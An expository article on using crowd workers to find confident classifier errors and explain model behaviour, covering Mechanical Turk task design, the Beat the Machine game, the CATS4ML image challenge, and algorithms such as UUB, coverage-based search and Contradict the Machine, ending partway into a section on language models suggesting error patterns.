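# Crowd computing for the robustness and interpretability of AI systems

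## What crowd computing is and what it can do for AI systems

In crowd computing, many people work over the internet on the parts of a computation that machines do badly. For example, thousands of people might each label a photograph or transcribe a minute of speech, and a program then combines their answers. The term is not clearly distinct from *crowdsourcing*, which Daniel, Kucherbaev and colleagues (2018), in *Quality Control in Crowdsourcing*, define as handing a piece of work to a crowd through an open call.

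Artificial intelligence (AI) has depended on this labour since the 2000s. Most current AI systems contain a machine learning model, a program that extracts statistical patterns from a large set of examples called training data. Somebody usually has to label each example with what it shows. Yang, Bozzon and colleagues (2023), in *Human-centered AI*, describe two established uses of crowds: labelling training data and helping a running system when the model alone does not perform well enough. People can also examine a finished model to find the cases it gets wrong and work out what its predictions depend on.

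### How a crowd task works

The requester, the person or organisation that wants the work done, first splits it into tasks that a stranger can finish in a few minutes. The requester then posts the tasks on a platform, a website where crowd workers (people who do short, usually paid, tasks) choose what to work on. Posts on Amazon Mechanical Turk, the best-known platform, contained directions, the reward and the qualifications a worker needed (Pew Research Center, 2016). Amazon took a commission on top of the reward. Other platforms run contests, in which workers submit finished designs to compete for a fixed budget, or auctions, in which they bid for a job.

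Amazon opened Mechanical Turk in 2005 and closed it on September 30, 2026. A typical task paid a few cents, and Amazon said the platform had more than 500,000 workers in 190 countries, according to The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026). The name still appears throughout the research literature, but the work has moved to companies such as Prolific, Scale AI and Mercor, and buyers now pay more often for selected workforces and expert annotation.

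Recruiting crowd workers starts with a filter on who can take part. For *What Should You Know?*, Sharifi Noorian, Qiu and colleagues (2022) hired 300 workers on Prolific for each of two photograph annotation tasks. They accepted only workers with an approval rate (the share of past submissions that requesters had accepted) above 90%, and they let nobody do both tasks, in case practice at one affected the other. A narrow filter can be expensive. *In Crowd Veritas*, a 2025 work on misinformation, includes a survey that needed 300 people who had already taken part in a study running over several sessions. It reports that 729 workers had completed the task by the time the researchers had their 300, after up to four rounds of recruitment on a platform.

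The requester then writes the instructions. More detail can improve the answers, but it also puts workers off taking the task, since they have to read it all first, as *Towards AI-Empowered Crowdsourcing* (2022) points out. One remedy is to post a few trial copies of the task, ask the workers what confused them, and rewrite the instructions. The workers then answer, usually through a simple web form, though some tasks require them to draw boxes on a picture or write an explanation.

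The requester cannot assume the answers are reliable because, as Daniel and colleagues note, workers' skills and motives are unknown and vary widely. A requester may mix in questions with known answers or set a minimum time, such as the three seconds per question that the misinformation survey required. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues read a random sample of the annotations and found the quality satisfactory. Such a check will expose careless work if there is much of it, but it does not measure how many errors remain.

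Payment depends on the check. On Mechanical Turk, requesters had 30 days to approve or reject a finished task before the platform approved it automatically, and they could add a bonus, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's *Closure FAQs* (2026). This gave requesters a good deal of power. In *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here* (2026), Kauffman, a former worker and organiser on the platform, recounts mass rejections of completed work and account suspensions caused by faulty algorithms. Research projects now often set an hourly rate and convert it to a payment per task. The misinformation survey paid $2, based on the US minimum wage and the time the task took. Sharifi Noorian and colleagues paid $1.15, or about $10.25 an hour, which implies a task of just under seven minutes.

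The last step, aggregation, turns several workers' answers to one question into a single answer or a distribution of answers. The simplest method is a majority vote. *Human-in-the-loop Machine Learning* (Wang, Guo and Chen, 2022) describes refinements that give some workers' answers more weight than others.

Each of these steps can change the result. In *On the State of Reporting in Crowdsourcing Experiments*, Ramírez, Sayin and colleagues (2021) examined how researchers had reported 171 crowd experiments and drew up a checklist, because a study that leaves out its instructions, pay or rejection rules is hard to repeat. They also warn that if a requester posts two versions of a task side by side and workers choose between them, a difference in the answers may come from the workers rather than the versions.

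### Who the crowd is

The word *crowd* covers people in quite different roles. Paid crowd workers are the easiest to hire in large numbers, and most of the research is about them. They are well suited to questions that require only common knowledge, such as what room a photograph shows.

Volunteers and specialists join because they care about the subject or know it well. Wikipedia, for example, relies on volunteers. For a medical scan or a legal text, a requester may need trained people, who are fewer and cost more. A vote among hundreds of laypeople is a poor substitute for them.

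The users of a deployed system are a crowd that nobody recruits. They come across its failures while using it for their own purposes, with inputs that testers might not have thought of. But each user sees only their own cases, and many will not bother to report a problem.

### Robustness, interpretability and confident mistakes

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), quotes an international standard that defines robustness as a system's ability to "maintain its level of performance under a variety of circumstances". NIST includes uses that nobody anticipated among those circumstances. *A.I. Robustness* (Tocchetti, Corti and colleagues, 2022) summarised 380 papers and found the concept ill-defined. It separates adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs that an attacker has altered, often imperceptibly, to force an error,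 from natural robustness, which concerns ordinary problems such as poor light or data unlike the training examples. Far more of the work it reviewed dealt with attacks. Crowds have more to offer on natural robustness, because people can easily see that a photograph is dark or a room is unusually furnished, but cannot detect an alteration too small to see.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives the standard definition of interpretability: "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The paper also distinguishes local from global interpretability. A local explanation accounts for one decision, such as why a bank's model rejected a particular loan application. A global explanation describes the patterns a model uses in general. Work on crowds often uses "global" in a narrower sense, for explanations of how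 a model treats a whole class of inputs, such as all photographs of kitchens.

Doshi-Velez and Kim also argue that anyone who cares about failures should want explanations, because no set of tests can cover every situation in which a complex system might go wrong. An explanation can expose a fault in what the model relies on before the tests include the situation that triggers it.

A classifier, a model that sorts inputs into categories, normally assigns a probability to each category, and its confidence is the probability of the category it chooses. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) divides errors into known unknowns, where low confidence warns of a possible mistake, and unknown unknowns, where confidence is high. In the paper's example, all the dogs in the training data are black and all the cats are white or brown, so a model can learn to rely on colour and then label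 a white dog a cat with near certainty.

The division matters in practice because developers often have the system pass low-confidence cases to a person and handle the others alone. This catches known unknowns but misses cases like the white dog, where the system is confident in a wrong answer.

### What people can say about one wrong answer

Sharifi Noorian and colleagues built a system for describing unknown unknowns. They give the example of a kitchen photograph that an image classifier labels as a conference room with high confidence. A developer would want to know four things about this error, and people can help with all of them.

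Anyone can tell at a glance whether the answer is wrong. A program can also tell if the photograph comes from a test set with correct labels. But photographs that arrive after deployment have no labels, and in this case the system's high confidence gives nobody a reason to check.

A saliency map is a common tool for finding out what a model used to make a prediction. It is a picture that highlights the pixels to which the prediction is most sensitive. In this case the bright areas lay over a chair and the ceiling. The map contains no words, so a person has to look at the bright areas and supply a concept, meaning something people can name in an input, such as an object, a colour or a relation between objects. Even then, a bright patch on a chair could reflect the chair's shape, its colour or its place in the room, and Tocchetti and colleagues note that saliency maps do not show which.

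To recognize a kitchen, the model should have used the microwave, the oven, the counter and the sink. Inspecting the model could not produce this list, because it is a fact about kitchens. The list should also include relations between objects, since a sink suggests a kitchen when it is next to an oven but a bathroom when it is next to a mirror.

The developer cannot tell from a single photograph whether the mistake is a fluke or part of a systematic failure, which is a group of cases that share a describable feature and on which the model errs much more often than it does overall. The answers about the oven and the chair turn the mistake into a description that people or software can use to search for similar cases, such as "kitchens labelled as conference rooms where the model missed the oven". Someone still has to check the photographs that the search finds.

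### The proposal of Gadiraju and Yang

Ujwal Gadiraju and Jie Yang of Delft University of Technology made the general case for using crowds in this way in a 2020 workshop paper, *What Can Crowd Computing Do for the Next Generation of AI Systems?* They observed that researchers and practitioners had until then used crowds mainly to create training data, one item at a time. They proposed "crowd conceptual computing", in which workers contribute knowledge at the level of concepts.

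Gadiraju and Yang begin with the weaknesses of machine learning models, which often pick up spurious correlations, like the colour of the dogs, and fail on inputs slightly different from the training data. More and better data would help, but it is expensive, and sometimes nobody can collect it because the important cases are too rare or the world keeps changing. Many researchers therefore want to combine learned models with the kind of explicit knowledge that older, rule-based AI used. The history of expert systems, programs built from hand-written rules, suggests that a single task can require more of this knowledge than existing databases hold or individuals can provide, but a crowd on the internet might be large enough to supply it.

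Gadiraju and Yang then explain why workers should contribute concepts rather than labels for single items. In their view, an unknown unknown arises because a concept is missing or underrepresented in the model, and any one concept can appear in countless different images. Crowds had already searched for unknown unknowns before 2020 and added the examples they found to the training data. Gadiraju and Yang consider this slow and doubt that it works well, since a model that learns shallow patterns may learn another from the new examples. The robustness half of their proposal is therefore to have workers state the missing concept, because one statement covers all of the images at once.

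For interpretability, people describe what a model has learned. Gadiraju and Yang argue that an explanation should use concepts that match people's own and let people ask about several concepts together, including absent ones. For example, a developer might want to know how the model labels rooms that have a sink but no oven. With saliency maps, users have to work out for themselves what the highlighted pixels mean. The global methods of the time represented a concept as a set of example image patches or pieces of text, which doesn't allow such questions either. People could supply the missing vocabulary by naming what they see.

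Gadiraju and Yang present this as a vision paper, and it contains no experiments. It does not show that workers can state missing concepts reliably or that a model improves when they do, and it argues against item-by-item work without measurements to support the criticism. They describe creating such knowledge as a complex, open-ended task that needs further research, including on how to draw on workers' creativity. A requester can check a label such as "kitchen" against a known answer, but this knowledge is much harder to check because there may be no known answer to what a model is missing.

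Others were slow to take up the idea. Two years later, Tocchetti and colleagues called diagnosis by people one of the most notable absences from the robustness literature, and found only a few studies that used human abilities to identify a model's potential failures. Yang co-authored both the proposal and that survey, so the survey's assessment is not independent. But the review by Wang and colleagues, who had no part in the proposal, also suggests slow uptake. They list crowd workers among the people who prepare data and suggest features for a model to use, but list only AI engineers and domain experts for assessing and explaining a finished model.

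## Paying people to find a model's confident mistakes

Researchers tried paying crowd workers to find models' mistakes long before Gadiraju and Yang proposed collecting concepts from crowds. *Beat the Machine* (Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost, 2011) describes a game in which workers submit web pages that they expect a classifier to get wrong. The more confident the classifier is in its wrong answer, the more the worker earns. A longer journal version followed in 2015.

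The problem came from online advertising. Advertisers do not want their ads to appear on racist or pornographic pages, so a firm may use a classifier to screen pages first. The game tested two such classifiers, one for hate speech and one for adult content.

### Why random checking misses rare errors

A firm whose classifier labels a hate page as harmless may never find out, whereas a bank that misses a fraudulent card payment usually hears about it from the customer. Somebody therefore has to look for the classifier's mistakes, and the obvious method is to draw pages at random and have people check its answers.

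Attenberg and colleagues show why checking a random sample works badly. Suppose that 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech and that the classifier errs on 5% of each class. (The paper prints "95% error rate" where it means 95% accuracy.) A random sample of 20,000 pages would contain about 20 hate pages, and the classifier would miss one of them. It would also wrongly flag about 1,000 of the 19,980 harmless pages. People would have to inspect all 20,000 pages to find the one error the firm most wants to know about.

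The cost depends on who does the checking. According to *Crowdsourcing using Mechanical Turk* (Ipeirotis, 2011), a talk on the same project, a student intern could check 200 websites an hour for adult content for $15, while Mechanical Turk workers could check 2,500 an hour for $12. At those rates, checking 20,000 pages once each would cost $1,500 with interns or $96 with the crowd, though reliable answers often take more than one opinion per page.

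Unusual kinds of hate speech are even harder to find. Attenberg and colleagues mention real pages expressing hatred of dwarves and of data miners. If one such kind made up 1% of hate pages and the classifier missed all of it, a random check would find one example per 100,000 pages.

Developers can find more mistakes for the same effort by checking the cases where the model is least confident, but these mistakes are known unknowns, and looking for them steers people away from the confident ones.

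### How the game changed

In the first version, a worker received 1 cent for every five web addresses submitted and up to 50 cents for each page that the classifier got wrong. The researchers separately recruited people they trusted to judge what each page contained. These judgments took from a few minutes to a few hours, and until they arrived, workers could not tell whether their tactics were succeeding.

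The researchers then had the classifier label each page immediately and show the player the result. Players who thought the label was wrong could submit the page for provisional points, which became money once a judge confirmed the error. This removed much of the delay but exposed two other problems. Players chose the easiest errors to find, which were harmless pages flagged as hate speech. Such errors are plentiful, as the thousand false alarms in the example suggest, and the researchers were not looking for them. Some players also cheated by submitting random addresses and always claiming that the classifier was wrong, in the hope that a judge would agree.

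The next version split the game into two tasks. In one, workers looked only for offensive pages that the classifier labelled harmless, and in the other, only for harmless pages that it labelled offensive. Workers found this easier to understand. The system could also reject many useless submissions without a judge, such as pages that the classifier clearly labelled as hate speech when the task was to find hate speech it had missed.

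### A bonus that grows with confidence

A flat bonus gives players no reason to prefer a confident error to a borderline one, so the final version tied the bonus to the classifier's confidence. For example, if a player submits a racist page that the classifier labels harmless with nearly 100% confidence, and a judge confirms that the page is racist, the player gets the top bonus of 1,000 points, worth 50 cents.

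If the confidence was 75%, the bonus was "proportionally smaller". Read literally, this means 750 points, or 37.5 cents. But the paper gives no formula, and it describes the reward for a low-confidence error as small, while the literal reading would pay more than 25 cents for an error at 51% confidence. The scale may therefore have started at 50%, where a two-way classifier favours neither answer, in which case the 75% error would earn 25 cents.

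Players could also earn a small bonus when the classifier was right but had low confidence, for instance when it gave a hate page a 60% chance of being one.

Scaling the bonus to the classifier's confidence did not make players look for new kinds of error. Ipeirotis reported that once they had found a weakness in the classifier, they kept probing it, and gave pornography in several languages as an example. His talk sets out three levels of reward: the most for a confident error that nobody could have predicted, less for a confident error of a known kind, and the least for a case where the classifier was already uncertain. A later paper, *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018), likewise describes the game's reward as favouring confident mistakes from diverse addresses.

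### What the players found

Attenberg and colleagues compared the game with a stronger method than plain random checking. They divided the range of confidence scores into equal bands and drew the same number of pages from each, which brings in many more low-confidence pages than a random sample would.

| Classifier | Errors among pages sampled by confidence band | Errors among pages submitted in the game |
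|---|---|---|
| Adult content | 16% | over 25% |
| Hate speech | 9% | 27% |

The two columns measure slightly different things. Players could see the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so their column leaves out the pages they tried and dropped, whereas the people checking the sample had to judge every page in it. The researchers could also have raised the sample's yield by drawing more low-confidence pages, though this would have found fewer unknown unknowns.

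The severity of the errors is therefore better evidence for the game. In a quarter of the errors that players found, or roughly one submission in fifteen, the classifier had called an offensive page harmless with 100% confidence. In most of the errors in the sample, the classifier had been close to undecided.

The researchers also tested whether the players had found isolated oddities or systematic failures. They trained a new model only on errors from the game, to distinguish missed offensive pages from false alarms, and tested it on errors they had left out of the training. It did fairly well, so the errors must have had something in common. A model trained in the same way on the pages from the sample did worse. Each model performed poorly on the other's cases, so the two methods seem to find different kinds of error.

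The test shows that the errors form patterns, but some of the regularity may come from the players' habits, because players who keep returning to the same weakness will submit pages that resemble one another. Ipeirotis described the same problem in an earlier project, in which workers collected example pages for training. After a while they sent in pages much like the ones already there. The classifier looked excellent on held-back pages from the collection, but failed on kinds of page that the collection did not contain.

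### The CATS4ML image challenge

Google researchers later ran a similar search on photographs through a public competition called CATS4ML, short for Crowdsourcing Adverse Test Sets for Machine Learning. Aroyo and Paritosh (2021) introduced it in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*. They asked for ordinary, unaltered images that people can interpret reliably but many models confidently get wrong.

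According to the organisers' slides, *CATS4ML*, participants searched 1.3 million photographs from Open Images, a public collection with mostly machine-generated labels, and concentrated on 24 labels such as "muffin", "lipstick" and "Thanksgiving". They could not use their own pictures. They submitted image-label pairs, which earned points if human raters disagreed with the average score of several models. A photograph of a bagel that the models took for a doughnut could earn points twice, as a false "doughnut" and as a missed "bagel".

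Ten people submitted entries, producing 10,668 distinct valid image-label pairs. In *Is a picture of a bird a bird?*, Parrish, Hao and colleagues (2024) had 19 raters judge each pair, with 14 more for most of them, and counted an answer as clear if at least 66% agreed. By this standard, 38.5% of the pairs were ambiguous to people. For example, raters disagreed about whether the label "bird" applied to a painting of a bird, a team mascot and a whole roast chicken.

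At least one of six image models got 72.8% of the 6,564 clear pairs wrong, and all six got 710 wrong. The models were variants of an older design, InceptionV2, so the counts are a poor guide to current systems. The challenge aimed to collect unknown unknowns, but the counts include every disagreement between a model and the human majority, whatever the model's confidence, so they don't show how many it found.

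Two experts examined about a fifth of the pairs and drew up a list of failure types, which paid raters then applied to the model errors. Among the 710 hardest pairs, three types stood out, and one image could belong to several:

- In 55%, the image showed something that looked like the label, such as a bat for "bird".
- In 33%, it showed the right thing in an unusual form.
- In 30%, the background had misled the models.

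Unusual depictions were the most common of these across all the errors, and lookalikes were the least common. Poor image quality hardly mattered at any level of difficulty.

The challenge also revealed a weakness in any scheme that pays for errors, since somebody has to decide what counts as one. Attenberg and colleagues had assumed that nobody would dispute the truth about a page. Parrish and colleagues first asked raters whether a label applied to an image, and later asked different raters whether a machine's answer for the same image was correct. The verdict changed for 35.8% of the image-label pairs that went through both rounds. Most of these changes were to or from "ambiguous", and only 15 pairs switched between a clear yes and a clear no. Still, the wording of the question would have changed many participants' scores.

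### Why submissions cannot give an error rate

Players' submissions show that certain failures exist but not how often they occur, because players look wherever they expect to succeed. The label "bird" accounted for 26% of the CATS4ML pairs, but this does not mean that the models were especially bad at birds. Parrish and colleagues suggest that the share was high because the collection had many bird pictures, these were easy to browse, and participants knew many ways of depicting a bird.

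Similarly, the 27% for hate speech is the players' success rate, and the classifier's error rate on the web could be far lower. Ipeirotis put the players' rate at 10 to 100 times the base rate. A firm with two weaknesses to fix would want to know which lets through more pages, but it can't tell from the number of submissions for each. Ipeirotis planned to use the pages players had found as search queries, measure how common similar pages were, and pay more for the common kinds. A proper estimate of the failure rate needs a sample in which every case had a known chance of selection.

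A lack of submissions is also hard to interpret. The model may handle those cases well, or none of the players may have thought of them. What players think of depends on what they know. In an interview with the NYU Center for Data Science, Ipeirotis said that for a system meant to detect financial misconduct, he had asked independent financial analysts for cases that nobody had yet caught or might anticipate.

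### What happens when developers retrain on the errors

The natural next step is to add the errors, correctly labelled, to the training data. Attenberg and colleagues warned that this can be catastrophic. They gave the example of a straight line fitted to data, which tilts towards extreme points if they appear too often and then fits everything else worse. But boosting methods work very well by giving extra weight to the cases that the current model gets wrong. The outcome therefore depends on how much weight the errors get, and a developer who does not know how common they are has little basis for choosing it.

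Ipeirotis reported that in this project the team could not retrain the existing classifier on the errors without making it worse. Instead, they trained a separate model to recognize the kinds of page on which the classifier was likely to fail. This warned the firm about those pages, turning unknown unknowns into known unknowns.

Later results are more encouraging. Han, Dong and Demartini (2021), in *Iterative Human-in-the-Loop Discovery of Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, argue that asking workers to search for failing images does not scale, so they had an algorithm pick suspicious images from an existing collection. Retraining their model on the errors found this way improved its predictions and made it less confident on some of the images it still got wrong. But they had deliberately left three of the six kinds of object out of the original training data, so the new examples filled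 a large and obvious gap.

*Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data* (Lippmann, Spaan and Yang, 2024) tested retraining on three text classification tasks. The researchers provoked errors largely by altering words or letters automatically. Adding correctly labelled errors to the training data cut confident mistakes by about 11% for BERT, a small language model, and 7% for the larger Llama 2. Accuracy on unaltered text fell in nine of the twelve comparisons, but never by more than 1.7 percentage points. The additions amounted to only 2% of the original training set, which may be why accuracy fell so little.

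Lippmann and colleagues also asked people to explain the errors and write new training examples based on their explanations. This reduced confident mistakes by 16% on average. The effect varied widely by task, and in one comparison confident mistakes rose by 5% because several participants had not understood what the classifier was supposed to do. The work of 168 participants cost $1,072. The language model GPT-3.5 produced the same number of explanations and examples for $46, and these reduced confident mistakes by 22% on average. People did better than GPT-3.5 at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing, a task closer to everyday life.

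## Using algorithms to direct the human search for mistakes

Players in Attenberg and colleagues' web-page game decided for themselves where to look, and they kept probing a weakness once they found it. Later methods gave part of the search to an algorithm. In some, people only label cases that the algorithm picks. In others, people still invent cases or describe patterns, but the algorithm narrows what they work on or extends what they find.

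### Choosing which group of cases to check

*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World*, by Himabindu Lakkaraju of Stanford University and three colleagues at Microsoft Research, presents what they believed was the first algorithm for this search. Later researchers call the method UUB, after its second step, Bandit for Unknown Unknowns. They often use it as a baseline for newer methods, including the one that Sharifi Noorian and colleagues built.

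UUB needs a classifier, a pool of cases whose correct labels are unknown, and a limit on how many of them a person can check. It uses only the classifier's answers and confidence scores, so it works even on a commercial system whose inner workings are secret. The user names a critical class, a label that does harm when it is wrong, such as "harmless" for a hate page. UUB then searches only the cases that the classifier gave that label with confidence above a threshold. The threshold in the experiments was 65%, so the classifier may not have been very confident in some of the errors counted as "confident".

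The algorithm first divides the pool into groups of cases with similar features and similar confidence scores. A pattern-mining program proposes candidate groups, each with a description such as "contains the word *plot* but not the word *boring*". The algorithm then picks from these candidates one at a time, giving priority to groups that cover many of the remaining cases, have short descriptions, and have members that resemble one another more than they resemble members of other groups. It stops when every case belongs to a group.

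The next step is to decide which group a person should check. Lakkaraju and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler has a limited number of plays on several machines with unknown payout rates. Playing only the machine that has paid best so far risks missing a better one, but trying every machine equally wastes plays on bad ones. In UUB, each group is a machine. To play it, the algorithm draws a random case from the group and asks a person, called the oracle, for the correct label.

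The value of one check is:

value = (1 if the case is an error, otherwise 0) − γ × cost

The cost lies between 0 and 1, and γ sets how much it matters (0.2 in the experiments). For text, the researchers made the cost grow with length, since long reviews take more time to read. The objective is to find the sequence of checks with the highest total value within the budget.

The algorithm begins by checking one case from every group. After that it always picks the group with the highest score, which is the average value of past checks plus a bonus for uncertainty. A well-known rule of this kind, the upper confidence bound (UCB), is:

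score = mean + √(2 ln t / n)

Here *t* is the number of checks so far and *n* is the number in that group. Suppose checking costs nothing, and after 12 checks group A has had 10, with 3 errors, while group B has had 2, with none. A scores 0.3 + √(2 ln 12 / 10), or about 1.0. B scores 0 + √(2 ln 12 / 2), or about 1.6. The algorithm therefore picks the next case from B, even though all the known errors are in A, because two correct answers are weak evidence that B is free of errors. If further checks of B find no errors, the algorithm returns to A after four of them.

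Plain UCB assumes that reward rates stay the same, but in this search they change because each checked case leaves the pool, and a group that was full of errors eventually runs out of them. UUB therefore gives old results less weight. The weight is the number of cases left in the group now, divided by the number left when the result came in. A result from when 80 cases remained counts half as much once 40 remain. UUB also uses these weights to calculate the uncertainty bonus.

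The user ends up with a list of confirmed errors and a description of each group that contained them.

### How well UUB worked

In these experiments, a program rather than a person served as the oracle, looking up the correct labels stored with the datasets. The results therefore do not show how well UUB works when workers make mistakes. Lakkaraju and colleagues suggest that a real project could ask several workers to label the same item.

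They used four datasets: two collections of 10,000 sentences (mostly about films), 50,000 Amazon reviews, and 25,000 photographs of cats and dogs. In three of the datasets, they created blind spots by removing some kinds of example from the training data. For instance, they trained the photograph classifier only on black dogs and on cats that were not black. For the Amazon data, they trained the classifier on reviews of electronics and tested it on reviews of books. The budget in every experiment was a fifth of the pool.

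They measured regret, the difference between the value an ideal search would have collected and the value a method collected. UUB had the lowest regret of the bandit rules on three datasets. On the Amazon reviews, a general-purpose rule for changing rewards did slightly better, though its performance depended on a setting the user must choose. The complete method also beat random checking, checking the least confident cases in the pool, and checking the cases least like the training data. On the photographs, it often drew from groups of white chihuahuas and brown dogs, and less often from a group of white cats, which the classifier had seen in training.

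UUB assumes that errors clump and that the available features can tell the clumps apart. Lakkaraju and colleagues say that without such features no algorithm could do better than a blind search. For three of the four datasets, they removed whole kinds of example from the training data, which made the errors clump, so these datasets met the first assumption by design. The Amazon reviews are a fairer test because their errors came from an ordinary change in subject matter.

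### Rewarding variety

*A Coverage-Based Utility Model for Identifying Unknown Unknowns* (Bansal and Weld, 2018) pointed out a flaw in UUB's objective, which gives the tenth near-identical error as much value as the first error of a new kind. Since the easiest place to find another error is next to the last one, the algorithm tends to stay there. In the paper's version of the cat-and-dog test, most of the first five errors that an ideal bandit would return were similar-looking tabby cats near a cage.

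Bansal and Weld instead measure how much of the pool the known errors "cover". Each case in the pool contributes its similarity to the nearest known error, multiplied by the classifier's confidence in that case. A second error close to the first therefore adds little. An error in a crowded part of the pool adds more than an isolated one, so the measure also favours failures that are likely to recur. Their algorithm picks the case it expects to add the most coverage and updates its estimate of where errors lie after every answer.

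The new method achieved 24% to 46% more coverage than UUB on four datasets modelled on those of Lakkaraju and colleagues. This was expected, because UUB does not try to maximise coverage. UUB also achieved less coverage than simply checking the least confident cases in the pool. Coverage better suits a developer who wants to learn the range of a model's weaknesses, but it depends on how the algorithm measures similarity. Bansal and Weld compared photographs by their raw pixels, which can make two pictures of the same failure look unrelated.

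### Asking workers to contradict a rule

Both methods can find only errors already in the pool. In *Contradict the Machine*, Vandenhof and Law (2019) also let workers create new cases, but gave them a specific target.

Their method starts with the same inputs as UUB. A program learns a set of short rules that approximate when the classifier confidently assigns the critical label. One rule might be that a film review is positive if it contains "best" and does not contain "bad". The algorithm chooses a rule and shows it to a worker, along with a random case from the pool that fits it. The worker then has three options:

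- If the classifier's label is wrong, the worker reports the error.
- If the label is right, the worker edits the text so that the correct label changes but the rule still applies.
- If no such edit seems possible, the worker rejects the case.

For example, a worker could rewrite a positive review as "The best thing about this film is that it ends." The sentence contains "best" and not "bad", but it is clearly negative. If the classifier confidently labels it positive, the worker has created an unknown unknown. The output includes errors from the pool and errors that workers wrote, each linked to the rule it breaks.

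A bandit algorithm chooses the rules using Thompson sampling. It keeps a range of plausible success rates for each rule, draws a random value from each range, and picks the rule with the highest value. A rule that workers have rarely tried has a wide range, so its value is sometimes the highest, and workers try it again.

Vandenhof and Law tested the method with workers on Mechanical Turk, though their three-page paper does not give the number of workers. The classifiers were simple models whose only input was which words a text contained. The researchers again planted blind spots, this time by discarding one cluster of the training data. They compared the methods by the number of errors found minus the cost of the workers' actions.

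| Dataset | Gain over UUB |
|---|---|
| 10,000 film reviews | 67.5% |
| 500,000 Amazon food reviews | 32.1% |
| 5,000 text messages, spam or not | 68.5% |

The bandit contributed little to these gains, since choosing rules at random worked about as well. The rules themselves helped a great deal on the food reviews and text messages, but on the film reviews workers did about as well without them. Vandenhof and Law attribute this to the low precision of the film rules (60.7%), which means that many reviews fitted a rule even though the classifier had not confidently classified them as positive.

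The method therefore assumes that a few short rules can capture what the classifier does. This is reasonable for a model whose output depends only on which words are present. A modern language model also uses word order and context, so rules about single words would probably describe it less well. The method also assumes that workers can produce a realistic case on demand. They can easily rewrite a sentence, but Han and colleagues consider it unrealistic to ask them to make a photograph.

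### Describing a pattern once

A worker who notices that the classifier misreads sarcasm has found a whole group of errors, not just the one caused by a single sarcastic review. In *Towards Hybrid Human-AI Workflows for Unknown Unknown Detection*, Liu, Guerra and colleagues (2020) extended the web-page game by asking people to find such patterns in unknown unknowns. They then used the patterns to train a second classifier, which searches for more errors of the same kind.

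In the sarcasm example, workers would see a set of confident errors and state what they have in common. The second classifier would learn to recognise sarcastic praise and search a large pool of reviews for likely errors. The developer would get these candidate errors and a verbal description of the weakness. This is close to the concept-level work Gadiraju and Yang proposed in the same year.

The approach works only if people can describe the pattern in words and a classifier can learn it. People can describe sarcasm more easily than a classifier can learn to recognise it, and a second classifier that also fails to recognise sarcasm will return the wrong reviews. A case can also fit the pattern without being an error, so somebody still has to check the candidates. Han and colleagues add that people may find it hard to define patterns in complex photographs.

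### Searching again after each round of retraining

The methods described so far search for errors in a fixed model. Han and colleagues retrain the model after each batch of discoveries and then search again, because the new version has different weaknesses.

Their algorithm looks for photographs that people and the model group differently. For example, people's descriptions place a picture of an aeroplane with other aeroplanes, but a model that has never seen one may place it among birds. Each round has four steps:

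1. The model labels about 1,000 photographs.
2. People describe each photograph in a sentence, and a program extracts the nouns and works out which objects they mention most.
3. For each photograph that the model labelled with at least 65% confidence, the program lists the 100 most similar photographs twice, once according to the model's features and once according to people's nouns. It then measures how far the two lists agree.
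4. The 100 photographs with the least agreement join the training data, labelled with the noun that people used most. The model trains again, and the next round begins with new photographs.

The process stops when the training data represents every kind of object well. It produces a better model and a set of errors.

In the experiment, the model began with about 1,000 photographs of birds, zebras and trains, while the test photographs also included aeroplanes, giraffes and clocks. Its accuracy rose from 46% to 82% by the tenth round and improved little after that. When the researchers added only photographs of the three missing kinds, accuracy reached 83% by the fifth round, but developers can do this only if they already know what is missing. In the longer process, mistakes on the original three kinds rose from 2.8% of all predictions in the first round to 5.7% in the nineteenth and final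 round.

Of the first 100 photographs that the algorithm picked, 55 showed one of the missing kinds, compared with about 51 expected from a random selection of test photographs. This comparison slightly understates the algorithm's performance, because it chose only among confident predictions, which were probably correct more often. The algorithm found more unknown unknowns than UUB or the method of Bansal and Weld. However, for the first 500 or so additions, retraining on Bansal and Weld's selection improved predictions more, because that selection covered the missing kinds more evenly.

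Han and colleagues used captions that Mechanical Turk workers had already written for a public image collection, five per photograph, instead of recruiting workers for the experiment. A project without such captions would need about 5,000 new descriptions per round to choose 100 photographs. This is a lot of labour, and comparing the lists may be unnecessary. The descriptions usually name the main object, so a program could check that word against the model's label. The experiment did not test this simpler method.

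### Searching a pool or inventing new cases

If the search finds an error in a pool of real cases, the system could plausibly make the same error in use. A developer can also draw a random sample from the pool to estimate how often such errors occur. But the search cannot find failures on kinds of cases that the pool lacks. If a company collected all its photographs in daylight, no choice of groups will reveal that the classifier fails at night.

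People who invent test cases can think of conditions, such as night-time, before the system encounters them. However, they find only the failures they can imagine, and some of the cases they imagine may never occur. A classifier might fail on a strangely worded review that no customer would write, and fixing that failure would help nobody. Rules and prompts can give workers ideas, but they also keep workers' attention on one part of the problem.

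| Method | What people do | When it misses a failure |
|---|---|---|
| UUB | Label cases from the pool | The errors are spread thinly over many groups, so no group looks promising |
| Bansal and Weld | Label cases from the pool | A new kind of error looks similar to a known one by the chosen measure |
| Vandenhof and Law | Report errors in the pool or edit cases to break a rule | No rule covers the failure, or nobody thinks of a suitable edit |
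| Liu and colleagues | Describe what errors have in common | People cannot state the pattern, or the second classifier cannot learn it |
| Han and colleagues | Describe every photograph | People's descriptions leave out the detail that matters |

No experiment compares searching the pool and writing new cases on equal terms. The closest is Contradict the Machine, in which the pool and the workers' own writing each supplied a substantial share of the errors. But part of its advantage over UUB may come from having two sources of cases, since UUB had only the pool.

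### Using a language model to suggest what went wrong

A language model can also look at errors and suggest what they have in common, a task that Liu and colleagues gave to people. Lippmann and colleagues asked both people and the much cheaper GPT-3.5 for such hypotheses in their retraining experiment.

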